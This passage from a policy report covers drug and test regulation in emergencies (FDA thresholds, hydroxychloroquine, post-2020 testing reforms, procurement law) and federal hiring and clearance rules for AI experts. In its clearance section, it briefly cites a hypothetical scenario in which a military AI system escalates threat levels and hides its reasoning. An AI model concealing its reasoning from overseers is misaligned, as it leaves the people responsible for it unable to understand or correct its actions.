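| Weight on harm (*w*) | Threshold for approval | Longest wait the regulator would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25 days |
| 3 | 0.75 | 75 days |
| 9 | 0.90 | 100 days, when no benefit remains |

In an epidemic, a day's delay does more harm as infections rise. If a 25-day wait is the longest that can be justified when the daily harm stays constant, the limit falls to about 11 days when the harm starts at the same level but doubles every five days. A regulator that keeps to its ordinary timetable would therefore wait too long even without any bias against approval.

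Waiting is worthwhile only if it produces evidence. Part of the delay in February 2020 produced none, because most laboratories lacked the samples they needed to validate a test.

The model treats *p* as fixed, but a regulator's standard affects which products companies submit. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the company knows more about its product than the regulator does, and it decides whether to test further, apply or give up. A strict standard deters some companies from submitting weak products, so lowering the threshold could attract worse applications. Even a regulator with no fear of blame might therefore reasonably set the threshold higher than the formula suggests. Bad approvals may also make people distrust the next product, which is another legitimate reason for a *w* above 1.

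### Error rates for different diseases

Regulators usually accept a 2.5 percent chance that a trial of an ineffective drug will lead them to approve it. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the error rate that would do the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases.

The method is easiest to follow in an earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015). Montazerhodjat and Lo gave each disease a severity score between 0 and 1, based on deaths and years lived with disability, and used it as the harm per patient from rejecting an effective drug. They set the harm from approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, their estimate of the average burden of medical side effects. They assumed an even chance that the drug worked, and counted the harm to trial participants and to other patients who had to wait. They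 then found the trial size and error rate that minimised the total expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best rate of wrong approvals | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

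Under the threshold model, a drug for pancreatic cancer is worth approving if it has more than about a 9 percent chance of working (0.07/0.78), and a drug for prostate cancer if it has more than about a 58 percent chance (0.07/0.12). The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Raising the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50 to 60 percent raises the best error rate from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. Assuming the same harm from side effects for every drug is also crude, since some cancer drugs are far more toxic than others.

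The standard rate was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. Fear of blame should make a regulator too strict for all of them, so habit explains the pattern better. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that the usual error rates came from quality testing in manufacturing. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that the first approach in the agency's new guidance is still to calibrate trials to the rate of wrong approvals.

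### Blame for being too slow

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers a broader account of the FDA's incentives. He argues that the agency's power rests on its reputation, which it has to maintain with Congress, scientists, companies and patients at once. Miller's review, "Drug Kingpin" in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the two errors have very different consequences for the regulator. Both think officials respond to criticism, but in Carpenter's account some of it pushes them to approve.

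In the 1980s, patients with AIDS and cancer demanded faster access to drugs. The FDA let some patients without alternatives use experimental drugs, and it began accepting fewer trials or quicker measures of success. A former FDA employee, reviewing Carpenter's book for the magazine Asterisk, says that this pressure strongly counteracted the agency's caution and that the FDA has recently been the world's fastest drug reviewer.

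Deadlines can have a similar effect. Carpenter told *Harvard Magazine* ("Prescription for Error?", 2008) that investors, analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a review deadline approaches, and that reviewers want to avoid their criticism.

Some of the delay came simply from a shortage of staff. One study by Carpenter and colleagues found that every 100 additional FDA staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a review of 15 empirical studies. Another of Carpenter's studies found that drugs for diseases with more media coverage and richer patient groups got through review faster. This is the closest the literature comes to statistical evidence that outside pressure changes the FDA's behaviour, and it suggests that pressure speeds up reviews.

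*Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* (Craven, 2026), a news report on the review, quotes its finding that the FDA is usually more cautious than its advisory committees when it disagrees with them. But the agency has also approved drugs against their advice, including eteplirsen for muscular dystrophy in 2016, after strong lobbying by patients, and aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease in 2021.

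All these findings come from a small literature. Ten of the 15 studies mainly measured how fast the FDA decided, which is weak evidence of whether it decided well, and Carpenter or one other researcher led eight of them.

Errors of approval can also be hard to see. An FDA scientist estimated in a disputed memorandum that the painkiller Vioxx caused 27,000 to 55,000 more deaths from 1999 to 2003 than similar drugs would have. Heart attacks are common, so a family could not know whether the drug had caused one. Thalidomide's victims were visible because their birth defects were distinctive. Seidman points out that people spend almost without limit to rescue one trapped miner but comparatively little per life on mine safety. People who favour identifiable victims may therefore regulate too little as well as too much.

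### Hydroxychloroquine

The clearest case from 2020 of a regulator wrongly approving a treatment under pressure is the FDA's decision on two malaria drugs. On 28 March the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an HHS agency that develops medical countermeasures, requested an emergency use authorization for hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine from the federal stockpile, and the FDA granted it the same day. President Trump repeatedly promoted the drugs, and critics accused the agency of putting politics before science, according to The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020).

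The evidence for chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine was thin. In its later memorandum, the FDA (2020) listed laboratory studies, a brief report on 100 patients in China with an unspecified comparison group, and a nonrandomized French study in which 20 patients received hydroxychloroquine. The agency still had legitimate reasons to consider the drugs. Their side effects were well known, because doctors had long prescribed both for malaria and hydroxychloroquine for arthritis and lupus. The emergency use authorization covered only hospital patients who could not join a trial. Doctors were already using the drugs widely for COVID-19, which made it hard to supply other patients and clinical trials.

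Test developers had faced the same legal standard in February, and the FDA had expected them to supply patient samples that few could get. BARDA had political support and a stock of pills. The contrast suggests that the amount of evidence the FDA required depended partly on who applied.

The FDA revoked the EUA on 15 June, after 79 days. A trial of 150 hospital patients had found that the drug cleared the virus no faster than standard care, and a much larger trial had found no effect on deaths. Doctors were reporting serious heart problems in patients who took it. The agency also acted because its reviewers found, without relying on new trials, that the earlier laboratory studies had compared the wrong drug concentrations and that the authorized doses were unlikely to act against the virus. A longer review in March might have caught this.

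Rick Bright, who had worked at BARDA, objected that some of the imported malaria drugs came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected. Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020) reported that he was trying to get his job back after a transfer to NIH, and that the FDA replied that the drugs had met its standards in its own tests.

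The case also weakens the argument for one proposed reform. Three days before the authorization, Hooper and Henderson (2020), in *FDA Shouldn't Keep Safe Drugs Off the Market*, urged Congress to stop requiring proof that drugs work, arguing that the requirement brought slight benefit at tremendous cost. Hydroxychloroquine, which had an established safety record, is the kind of drug that would do well under such a system. It took randomized trials to show that it did not work against COVID-19.

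The threshold model is not enough to prove that the FDA was biased towards approval. Suppose the drug had a 10 percent chance of working. If the possible harm equalled the possible benefit, approving it would mean counting harm at about a ninth of its true weight. If the harm was only a tenth as large as the benefit, the correct threshold was 9 percent and approval was reasonable. Nobody knew these values in March, so nobody can infer from a single decision how much weight officials gave to harm.

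### When delay becomes visible

An emergency could reverse the usual asymmetry, because people can see deaths mounting while a regulator deliberates. Tabarrok argued in *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) that this had happened. He cited the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who had blamed the FDA for holding home tests to a standard better suited to doctors' offices, and Vivek Murthy, the nominee for surgeon general, who thought the agency had been too conservative.

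Tabarrok had also publicised a count of 14,696 American COVID-19 deaths since Pfizer applied for its vaccine's EUA. The count made the delay vivid, but it does not measure the harm the delay caused, because many of those people had caught the virus before a vaccine could have protected them. The delay harmed people who became infected later and would have been immune if vaccination had started sooner. How much harm it did depended on how many doses were ready.

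In February 2020 the harm from delay was still hard to see, because there were too few tests to show how many people were infected. The FDA relaxed its policy on 29 February, after severe public criticism, which fits the theory that blame drives decisions. But the agency had learned only eight days earlier how few public health laboratories were using the CDC's kit, so officials may have been responding to that news instead. When they later gave GAO their reasons for requiring EUAs, they did not mention fear of criticism, though officials seldom admit to that.

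In March the FDA moved sharply the other way, authorizing the malaria drugs and letting unreviewed antibody tests onto the market. It tightened both policies within three months, after results came in. Officials may have been reacting to blame, first for delay and then for harm, or they may have been learning from mistakes in a fast-moving situation. No study has separated these two explanations for the decisions. Doing so would require internal messages from the time, or a comparison of products with similar evidence but different amounts of public attention.

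The vaccines show that pressure for speed doesn't have to lower the standard of evidence. The former FDA employee in Asterisk attributes their quick authorization partly to the agency's need to protect its reputation. The FDA told manufacturers early what evidence it would want and advised them frequently during their trials, and its reviewers then worked around the clock on the data. In the model's terms, these steps shortened the wait (*t*), whereas in its hydroxychloroquine decision the agency accepted a lower chance that the product worked (*p*).

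## Which reforms were made after 2020, and which lasted

The FDA's policy changes in the spring of 2020 were temporary, but courts and governments have since changed the permanent rules on testing and public purchasing. Some of these reforms lasted little more than a year. The most important change for American laboratories came from a lawsuit over a 2024 FDA rule.

### Four reversals on laboratory-made tests

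The rules on whether a laboratory needs FDA permission for its own test changed direction four times in less than five years. The first change came in August 2020, when HHS barred the FDA from requiring review of laboratory-developed tests unless it first issued a formal regulation. HHS's *Rescission of Guidances and Other Informal Issuances Concerning Premarket Review* describes this as part of a campaign against duplicative rules. HHS also warned that laboratories that skipped review would not get federal liability protection for their tests.

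HHS had made the policy by announcement, so the next administration could drop it in the same way. The policy was gone from the department's website at least six months before HHS formally withdrew it on 15 November 2021, according to Mullen, Gibbs and Javitt in *HHS Revokes Trump-Administration LDT Policy*. During those months, a laboratory could not have told from the website whether the policy still applied.

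The VALID Act would have regulated commercial test kits and laboratory-made tests under one system. The Senate put it into a 2022 bill renewing the FDA's fees, but the final law left it out. The FDA then proposed its own rule in October 2023 and issued it on 6 May 2024. The rule added ten words to the agency's definition of diagnostic products so that it covered those made by a laboratory. The agency planned to phase in the requirements over about four years.

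Laboratories and their trade associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal district court in Texas struck the rule down. The Congressional Research Service summarises the judge's reasoning. The statute defines a device by listing seven physical things, such as an instrument, a machine or an implant, and then adding "other similar or related article". The FDA argued that a laboratory's test is a system made up of such things. The judge held that the test is a service a laboratory performs at a doctor's request, and that the final phrase covers only objects like those listed before it. He also found that nothing in the legislative record suggested a role for the FDA when Congress strengthened CLIA in 1988.

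The FDA let the deadline for an appeal pass on 30 April 2025 and deleted the ten words on 19 September. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) gives central estimates of $3.7 billion a year in lost benefits and $1.4 billion a year in saved costs, which implies a net loss of $2.3 billion a year. However, the ranges around the two estimates overlap, and neither estimate includes effects on innovation. The estimates could not have changed the outcome, because the court had already cancelled the rule.

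The ruling matters for emergencies because section 564 covers only medical products. If a laboratory's own test is a service, the FDA has no power to require an EUA for it, as Evans and Clayton argued in 2020. In a new outbreak, a certified laboratory could start testing patients as soon as it finished its CLIA checks, much as German laboratories did.

The ruling comes from one district court, and another judge could disagree if the FDA tried again. Congress could also give the FDA the power explicitly. Kits that a manufacturer or the CDC sends to other laboratories still count as devices. The ruling also doesn't help research laboratories without CLIA certification, such as the Seattle Flu Study's.

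The ruling also removes the safeguard of FDA review, which in 2020 caught defects that laboratories' own checks had missed. Laboratories that want liability protection may also be worse off, because the FDA might have no power to authorize their tests.

### Guidance on when to relax the rules for kits

The FDA can still relax its requirements for commercial kits, and it now has a written policy on when to do so, as GAO recommended in 2022. It published a draft on the same day as the 2024 rule and the final version in September 2025. Under the final policy, *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025), the FDA will weigh how urgently the country needs tests, the benefits and risks of using unreviewed ones, whether authorized alternatives exist, and whether anything reduces the risk of false results. That could be a manufacturer's record with the FDA, independent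 checking of the kind NIH did in RADx, or a promise to request an EUA within a reasonable time.

The guidance sets no number or deadline that would require the FDA to act, and it is not binding. It applies only after the HHS Secretary has made a section 564 declaration. It depends on the FDA knowing how much testing is going on, which the agency overestimated for most of February 2020. An official weighing the same four factors on 14 February 2020 might well have decided to wait.

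### What Congress passed and what it let expire

Congress's first broad pandemic reform became law on 29 December 2022 as part of a large spending bill. Sekar (2023) explains its sections in *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*. Two of those sections deal directly with the failures of February 2020.

Section 2303 lets the HHS Secretary sign contracts with public or private bodies to develop, validate and manufacture diagnostic tests quickly. The Secretary can sign them before declaring a public health emergency if a disease has significant potential to cause one. The section also gave the Secretary a year to publish a procedure for obtaining pathogen samples or substitutes, which most test developers lacked in early 2020.

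Section 2502 lets the FDA bring in outside experts to evaluate EUA requests for tests and make written recommendations. This could reduce the agency's workload when thousands of requests arrive, as they did in 2020 and 2021. It would not have helped in February 2020, when the FDA had almost nothing to review.

The act left unchanged most of the expiry dates in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) of 2006, the main American preparedness statute. Congress had renewed PAHPA in 2013 and 2019, each time with changes prompted by recent emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025), many of PAHPA's provisions expired in September 2023, and Congress extended several of them temporarily until 30 September 2025.

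A full renewal of the preparedness programs once looked likely. A Senate committee approved one by 17 votes to 3, according to the American Hospital Association's *Senate committee advances bill to reauthorize preparedness programs*. But Axios (2024) reported that disputes over issues such as drug shortages, along with repeated government funding deadlines, had made it unclear what a final deal would contain.

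Two House members, one from each party, introduced a new renewal bill on 24 November 2026, nearly 38 months after the first provisions expired. *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the lapse created uncertainty among health agencies and the companies that make medical countermeasures. The practical harm is hard to measure, because Congress can keep funding a programme after its authorization expires. The emergency exception for tests was never at risk, because section 564 has no expiry date.

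### Contracts signed in advance

The CDC has reduced its reliance on its own laboratories by contracting with commercial ones. In September 2024 it signed five-year agreements with Aegis, ARUP, Ginkgo Bioworks, Labcorp and Quest, which GovConWire (2024) valued at $118 million. According to the CDC, each of its programmes previously had its own contracts with commercial laboratories, and these covered only the pathogen that programme worked on. The new agreements cover any emerging pathogen and give the agency laboratory data on more than 200 conditions.

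Under these contracts, the laboratories would start a response at 10,000 tests a week and could grow to more than 100,000, according to CDC's *Strengthening Response to Public Health Threats through Expanded Laboratory Testing* (2024). If those figures are for all the laboratories together, the opening rate is about 60 times what the CDC managed between 18 January and 27 February 2020. But it is only about 4 tests a day per million people, slightly less than the UK's capacity on 28 January 2020. The higher rate is about 40 a day per million, compared with Germany's 600 in mid-March 2020. The contracts would fill the testing gap in the first weeks, but a large epidemic would soon need more.

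### Mpox in 2022 and bird flu from 2024

Two outbreaks in the United States have since shown how long a test takes to get from the CDC's network to the laboratories that doctors normally use. They are not evidence of how quickly laboratories could now design a test for an unknown virus, because the country already had a working, FDA-cleared test in both cases.

| | COVID-19, 2020 | Mpox, 2022 | H5N1 bird flu, 2024 |
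|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the count | Genome published, 10 January | First US case of the outbreak, 18 May | Virus confirmed in dairy cattle, 25 March |
| Test available at the start | None | CDC test, cleared in 2018 | CDC test, already cleared |
| Who could run it | CDC, then a few public health laboratories | Certain laboratories only | About 100 public health laboratories |
| Wider testing | Day 50: FDA lets certified laboratories use their own tests | Days 54 and 56: Mayo Clinic and Quest begin testing | About day 212: Quest announces a test for later that month |

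Mpox is related to smallpox, and the CDC had prepared a test for that family of viruses before the outbreak. But its clearance limited it to certain laboratories, and results could take a few days. In June 2022 HHS enlisted five commercial laboratory companies. Labcorp started testing first. Dark Daily reports that Mayo Clinic started on 11 July and Quest, which used a test it had developed, on 13 July. The FDA also cleared changes to the CDC's test so that more laboratories could run it.

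The formal waiver for mpox tests came on 7 September, 112 days after the first case, when the HHS Secretary made the section 564 declaration and the FDA issued its enforcement policy. By then commercial laboratories had been testing for about two months. The laboratories already had a test, and the commercial ones could lawfully start testing without the waiver.

Bird flu tests took longer to reach commercial laboratories, even though there were fewer legal barriers. The H5N1 strain spread among American dairy cows in 2024 and infected some farmworkers. In April, the CDC said it would not give its own kits to commercial companies but offered them a free licence to the design (*A/H5 influenza assay licensing for commercial manufacturers*, 2024). In June, its principal deputy director, Nirav Shah, told a reporter that the agency had distributed tests to about 100 public health laboratories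 and had roughly a million available. Researchers quoted in the reporter's article, republished by Medical Xpress (2024), objected that doctors seldom send samples to public health laboratories. Doctors mostly use large clinical laboratories, which did not have the test.

Even the public health laboratories needed a small waiver to test eye swabs, which the kit's clearance did not cover. Red eyes were the only symptom in the first dairy worker found to be infected that spring. The FDA used enforcement discretion to allow the swabs on 24 May, 60 days after the virus turned up in cattle, according to CDC's *Enforcement Discretion Granted for the Use of Conjunctival Swabs* (2024).

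Clinical laboratories could legally have made their own tests throughout. FDA's *Influenza Diagnostic Tests* (2024), a notice of 22 July, confirmed that certified laboratories did not need to apply first, but the 2024 rule had left many of them unsure. Their main trade association told KFF Health News, for *Bird Flu Tests Are Hard To Get*, that the rule was adding to the confusion and so slowing things down. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the association also objected to a companion draft on tests for immediate use in an outbreak, because it thought the draft would limit which laboratories could respond.

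Several laboratories chose to license the CDC's design and spent months on analyses and paperwork. Makers of commercial kits could not get an EUA from the FDA because there was no section 564 declaration for H5N1, so they had only the ordinary route of clearance. The Secretary could have made that declaration on the basis of a potential emergency. Laboratories might then have lost the FDA's leniency, as they did in February 2020, but only if the FDA had again chosen to withdraw it.

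On 10 June 2024, 77 days after H5 bird flu was confirmed in cattle, the CDC (2024) issued an open call for companies to develop H5 tests. It gave them two weeks to submit short proposals and planned to make awards under its authority to use other transaction agreements. In September it ordered H5 tests from four of the laboratories in its new five-year programme. On 23 October Quest Diagnostics (2024) announced that it would begin testing patients later that month. G2 Intelligence's *Labcorp, Quest, and ARUP Develop Bird Flu Tests with CDC Help* (2025) reports that three of the laboratories had released tests by January.

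With chemicals and advice from the CDC, the companies produced a test within a month or two of getting a contract. Most of the delay came earlier, while officials decided whether to involve companies and on what terms. HHS had lost time the same way when it bought respirators in 2020. A future order should be quicker because the umbrella agreement now exists, but an official still has to decide to place it.

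The delay probably did little harm. H5N1 did not spread readily between people, so nobody needed the commercial tests at scale. Even with permission, rural clinics could miss a patient's connection to a farm and order the wrong test. Other laboratories developed tests without CDC contracts. These tests could help the public health response only if officials received the results, and on 27 December the CDC (2024) reminded the laboratories to call their health department immediately after a positive result.

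### What became of the auditors' recommendations

The HHS Office of Inspector General made six recommendations in 2022 to the FDA, which accepted all of them. They included templates for a future unknown pathogen, a better system for tracking emergency use authorization requests, more help for inexperienced developers and formal channels for communicating with laboratories.

The FDA has made visible progress on guidance. In January 2025 it published a draft on how to validate tests for emerging pathogens, which was still not final that September. The auditors had found that developers needed more help with validation while patient samples were scarce. There is less visible progress on the recommendation for a national testing strategy, which depended on other agencies. In 2025 members of Congress proposed a law requiring HHS to publish a testing plan within a year and update it every three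 years (Congress Docket's *Improving development and distribution of diagnostic tests*), which suggests that no satisfactory plan existed.

The CDC also received six recommendations, in 2023, and reported more finished work. It had completed its framework for responding to outbreaks in April 2022 and added a section on managing laboratories that July. Both had been missing or in draft when the COVID-19 test kits failed. It had also written a quality plan for its laboratories. In October 2023 it was still working on an electronic document control system, meant to prevent staff from working with four versions of the same procedure. These are the CDC's own reports, which the HHS Office of Inspector General welcomed but had not audited.

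Bird flu testing in 2024 gave an early indication of how much had improved since 2020. The CDC's H5 test kit was faulty, as its coronavirus kit had been in 2020, but this time laboratories could work around the problem and keep testing. The agency told the companies that were licensing the design, but few others heard. Alex Greninger, whose laboratory at the University of Washington had struggled to get a coronavirus test authorized four years earlier, was developing his own H5 test and did not know about the fault. He told KFF Health News that he was "totally surprised" (*The CDC's Test for Bird Flu Works, but It Has Issues*).

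### Europe's stricter rules for in-house tests

The EU added conditions to the exemption that had worked well for Germany, while an American court freed laboratories from review. Regulation 2017/746 on diagnostic devices replaced the 1998 directive on 26 May 2022. Hospitals and other health institutions may still make tests for their own use without outside approval, but the tests must meet the regulation's general standards of safety and performance. An institution may not pass its test to another organization or manufacture it on an industrial scale.

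Further conditions, including ones on quality management and documentation, followed in May 2024. The strictest condition would allow an in-house test only if no equivalent on the market could meet the patients' needs equally well. The EU first postponed this condition to 2028 and then, in a 2024 amendment, to the end of 2030. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules more broadly.

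The conditions would matter little at the start of an outbreak, when no commercial test exists. The strictest one could matter a few weeks later, when the first kits go on sale and a laboratory has to justify keeping its own test. If many laboratories gave up their tests and the kits then proved faulty, Europe could end up depending on one product, as the United States did in February 2020. National authorities can allow exceptions in the interest of public health, but an official would again have to act in time.

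### Purchasing law

The UK replaced its procurement regulations with the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect on 24 February 2025. Public bodies may still make a direct award in extreme and unavoidable urgency, on much the same terms as under Regulation 32. The act also lets a minister permit direct awards by regulation for a class of purchases when this is necessary to protect life or public safety. The minister must revoke the regulations once the need has passed. This resembles the American system, in which a named official starts and ends the exception.

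The main change is that buyers must now publish a notice before making a direct award, as well as afterwards, though they can sign an urgent contract without waiting for challenges. They must also take reasonable steps to identify conflicts of interest, including those of ministers, and write an assessment of them before publishing the first notice.

These duties address some of what went wrong in the high-priority lane. An official handling an offer from a minister's friend would have to record the connection before the award. The duties are weaker for an MP or peer who only forwards an offer, because they cover people who influence the buying decision, and a referrer can deny having influenced it. A duty to publish also doesn't guarantee publication, since the health department had such a duty in 2020 and usually missed the deadline. Scotland kept its own regulations, so the act would not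 govern the Scottish government's purchases in another pandemic.

In the United States, an executive order of 15 April 2025 directed officials to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation back to provisions required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. Agencies began using the rewritten parts that year without waiting for a public rulemaking, through deviations (formal departures from the published text). Separately, an inflation adjustment in October 2025 raised the ordinary limit for the simplest purchases from $10,000 to $15,000, and the limit for simplified procedures from $250,000 to $350,000.

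A shorter rulebook may help new staff and small suppliers, but it should make little difference to large emergency purchases. Officials could already skip competition in January 2020 under the urgency exception. Congress wrote that exception and the minimum notice periods into statute, so officials could not remove either by rewriting the regulation.

### Which kinds of reform lasted

Announcements and guidance were the easiest reforms to make and to undo. HHS's statement of August 2020 lasted 15 months. The FDA's 2024 rule went through public comment, which should have made it harder to undo, but it lasted less than 11 months because it relied on a disputed reading of the statute. The 2025 guidance on kits is less vulnerable in court because it isn't binding, but for the same reason an FDA commissioner in a hurry could ignore it.

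Statutes have lasted better where Congress set no expiry date. Contracts bind both sides for a fixed term, and it helps that people practise using them. The CDC's agreements produced three tests within about four months, but they too will need renewing, possibly in a year when nobody is thinking about epidemics.

The habit of starting with public health laboratories has outlasted all of these reforms. In 2020, 2022 and 2024, the first response was a CDC test for those laboratories, and commercial laboratories joined weeks or months later. This makes some sense, because one trusted test makes results comparable and public health laboratories report positive cases directly to the officials who need to know. No law required the CDC to wait before involving companies, so changing the law would not have stopped this pattern.

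| Reform | Kind | Status in late 2026 | Tested in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS statement ending review of laboratory-made tests, August 2020 | Announcement | Withdrawn in November 2021 | Yes, during COVID-19, with confusion over insurance and liability |
| FDA rule on laboratory-made tests, May 2024 | Regulation | Struck down in March 2025, removed in September 2025 | Briefly; it added to confusion over H5N1 tests |
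| Ruling that laboratory-made tests are not devices, March 2025 | Court decision | Stands, with no appeal | No |
| FDA guidance on when to relax rules for kits, September 2025 | Guidance | Published, not binding | No |
| PREVENT Pandemics Act, December 2022 | Statute | Enacted, with no general expiry date | Not on the scale of 2020 |
| Renewal of PAHPA | Statute with expiry dates | Core powers expired in 2023; new bill introduced in November 2026 | Not applicable |
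| CDC contracts with five commercial laboratories, September 2024 | Contract | Due to run until 2029 | Partly, with H5N1 tests but little demand |
| EU conditions on in-house tests, from May 2022 | Regulation | Mostly in force; strictest condition postponed to the end of 2030 | Barely; mpox arrived before most conditions applied |
| UK Procurement Act 2023 | Statute | In force since February 2025 | No |
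| Rewritten US procurement regulation, from 2025 | Regulation, adopted by deviation | Agencies began using it in 2025 | No |

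## Hiring, clearance and ethics rules in an emergency

An agency needs staff to use its emergency powers, and in 2020 the CDC's test laboratory and HHS's contracting offices were both short of staff. The shortage could be worse in an AI emergency, because most experts on the newest systems work for the companies that build them. Rules on hiring, security clearance and conflicts of interest would determine how soon the government could borrow those experts.

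### The ordinary way to hire

Most federal civilian employees work in the competitive service, which dates from an 1883 law meant to stop politicians from giving jobs to their supporters. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes how agencies fill these jobs. An agency analyses the job, advertises it on the government's jobs website and checks that applicants are eligible, which usually means being a US citizen. It then tests their skills, ranks them, interviews some of the best and makes an offer.

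In May 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to hire faster, but it added four essay questions to the advertisements for all but the most junior jobs. One asks how the applicant would advance the president's policy priorities. An October 2025 executive order requires a committee in each agency to approve every vacancy.

The Office of Personnel Management's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* gives an average federal hiring time of 101 days in fiscal year 2024 and a target of 80 days for 2026 and 2027. At the 2024 average, an agency that started hiring on 10 January 2020, the day the virus's genome became public, would have finished around 20 April. At the target speed, it would have finished on 30 March, 19 days after the WHO declared a pandemic.

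Agencies have also been shrinking. President Trump froze most civilian hiring in January 2025, and OPM expected about 317,000 employees to leave the government that year. The freeze exempted national security and public safety jobs, so it would probably not have blocked hiring for an AI emergency.

OPM can let agencies skip some ordinary hiring steps. Under direct hire, an agency facing a critical need or a severe shortage of candidates must still advertise the job but does not have to rank applicants. OPM has approved direct hire for technical AI jobs through 2028, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration. OPM can also create an exception for a specific emergency. In March 2020 it let agencies fill temporary COVID-19 jobs for up to a year without the usual competition.

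### Three quicker routes

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, November 2025) examines how the government could bring in outside AI experts for a few days or weeks. It draws on interviews with current and former officials and outside specialists, and on a review of the laws agencies use to hire. It covers only US citizens and only hiring routes that avoid some or all of the ordinary competition. For each route, it considers whom an agency could hire, how long hiring would take, who would pay, what work the person could do and which ethics rules would apply. It could only estimate where the experts work, partly because companies are reluctant to describe their staff, so it is stronger on the law than on the supply of experts.

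| | Personnel exchange | Expert or consultant | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom an agency can hire | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Anyone | Usually anyone |
| Permitted work | Most work except supervising federal staff | Only work that regular staff do not do | Most work, including what regular staff do |
| Who pays | The agency, the lender or both | The agency, unless the expert waives pay | The agency |
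| Time limit | Two years, renewable once | None for occasional work | 60 days a year for a "critical hiring need" |
| Main obstacle | Excludes companies | Limits on the work | No sharing of costs |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow staff by signing an agreement with the lending organization. The lender may keep paying the person's salary, so the loan can cost the government nothing. But only nonprofit organizations and similar bodies can lend staff, which rules out most of the leading AI companies. The agency must certify a new lender, and it cannot do so until it has a particular person in mind. A lender can end the loan at any time, and it may want to in a crisis, when it most needs its own experts.

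Agencies can appoint an expert or consultant from a company, but not to do the work of regular employees or to fill in during staff shortages. In an emergency, though, an agency often needs more people to do what its staff already do. An agency with no AI testers could appoint one this way more easily than an agency whose few testers are overworked. The agency's reviewers also have to check the limits of each job, which takes time.

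NIH is also limited to 220 such experts at once, and the FDA appears to have no authority to appoint any. More reviewers would have helped the FDA during the pandemic, when its decisions on tests slowed and it left some tests unreviewed. Congress has since let it consult outside experts on test applications, but that is narrower than a general power to appoint them.

Schedule A is a set of hiring exceptions that OPM can extend without asking Congress, as it did in 2020. The most useful one for a sudden emergency lets an agency fill any "critical hiring need" for 30 days, renewable once. The agency has to pay the person itself, on the government scale.

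According to the Institute for Law & AI, even these quicker routes typically take three to six months, no faster than the 101-day average for ordinary hiring, though the two figures may not measure the same steps. The three-to-six-month estimate comes from a guidebook on personnel exchanges, which suggests that Schedule A hiring probably takes about as long and describes agencies that are in no particular hurry. The researchers think an agency could use the critical-need exception within days or a couple of weeks, so the longer estimate reflects agencies' habits more than the legal minimum.

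### Clearances

A new hire needs a security clearance to see classified information. A Secret clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely guarded intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, friends, employers and neighbours.

Only citizens can get a security clearance, although agencies can sometimes give others limited access. Non-citizens earned 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022, so the rule excludes many specialists. Illegal drug use in the previous year, including marijuana use in states that allow it, often disqualifies applicants too. Agencies differ in how strictly they judge older drug use. Some also take weeks or months to accept a clearance that another agency has already granted.

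An interim clearance lets someone start work while their background investigation continues. One interviewee said the Pentagon had recently cut the wait for one to days or weeks. But some agencies restrict interim holders so tightly that the clearance is of little use.

Some tasks in an AI emergency would not require a security clearance. An engineer could test a publicly available model without seeing any secrets. But she would need a clearance in one of the Institute for Law & AI's scenarios, in which a military AI system raises threat levels for forces in the Pacific and hides its reasoning. The institute's researchers recommend clearing experts in advance, because nobody can predict which kind of emergency will come.

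### Shares, salaries and conflicts of interest

Federal criminal law bars federal employees from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or outside employer. Stock options count as a financial interest from the day a company grants them, even if the holder cannot exercise them yet. Federal employees generally cannot accept outside pay for their government work. After they leave, they can never represent anyone before the government on a specific case in which they took a substantial part.

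An agency can relax some of these rules by designating someone it expects to work no more than 130 days in a year as a special government employee. Special government employees can keep drawing a salary from their usual employer. But criminal law still bars them from working on matters that affect their finances, and they still can't later represent anyone in a case they worked on. Agencies can sometimes grant waivers, usually case by case.

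Government pay is a greater obstacle to permanent hiring than to a short assignment. The America First Policy Institute puts the 2025 ceiling on ordinary federal salaries at $195,200 and says median software engineers at AI companies earn over $500,000. An appointed expert's pay is capped at a base rate of about $163,000 a year, or roughly $3,100 a week, compared with $9,600 at an AI company. Most AI companies could easily cover the weekly difference of about $6,500, and special government employee status allows them to.

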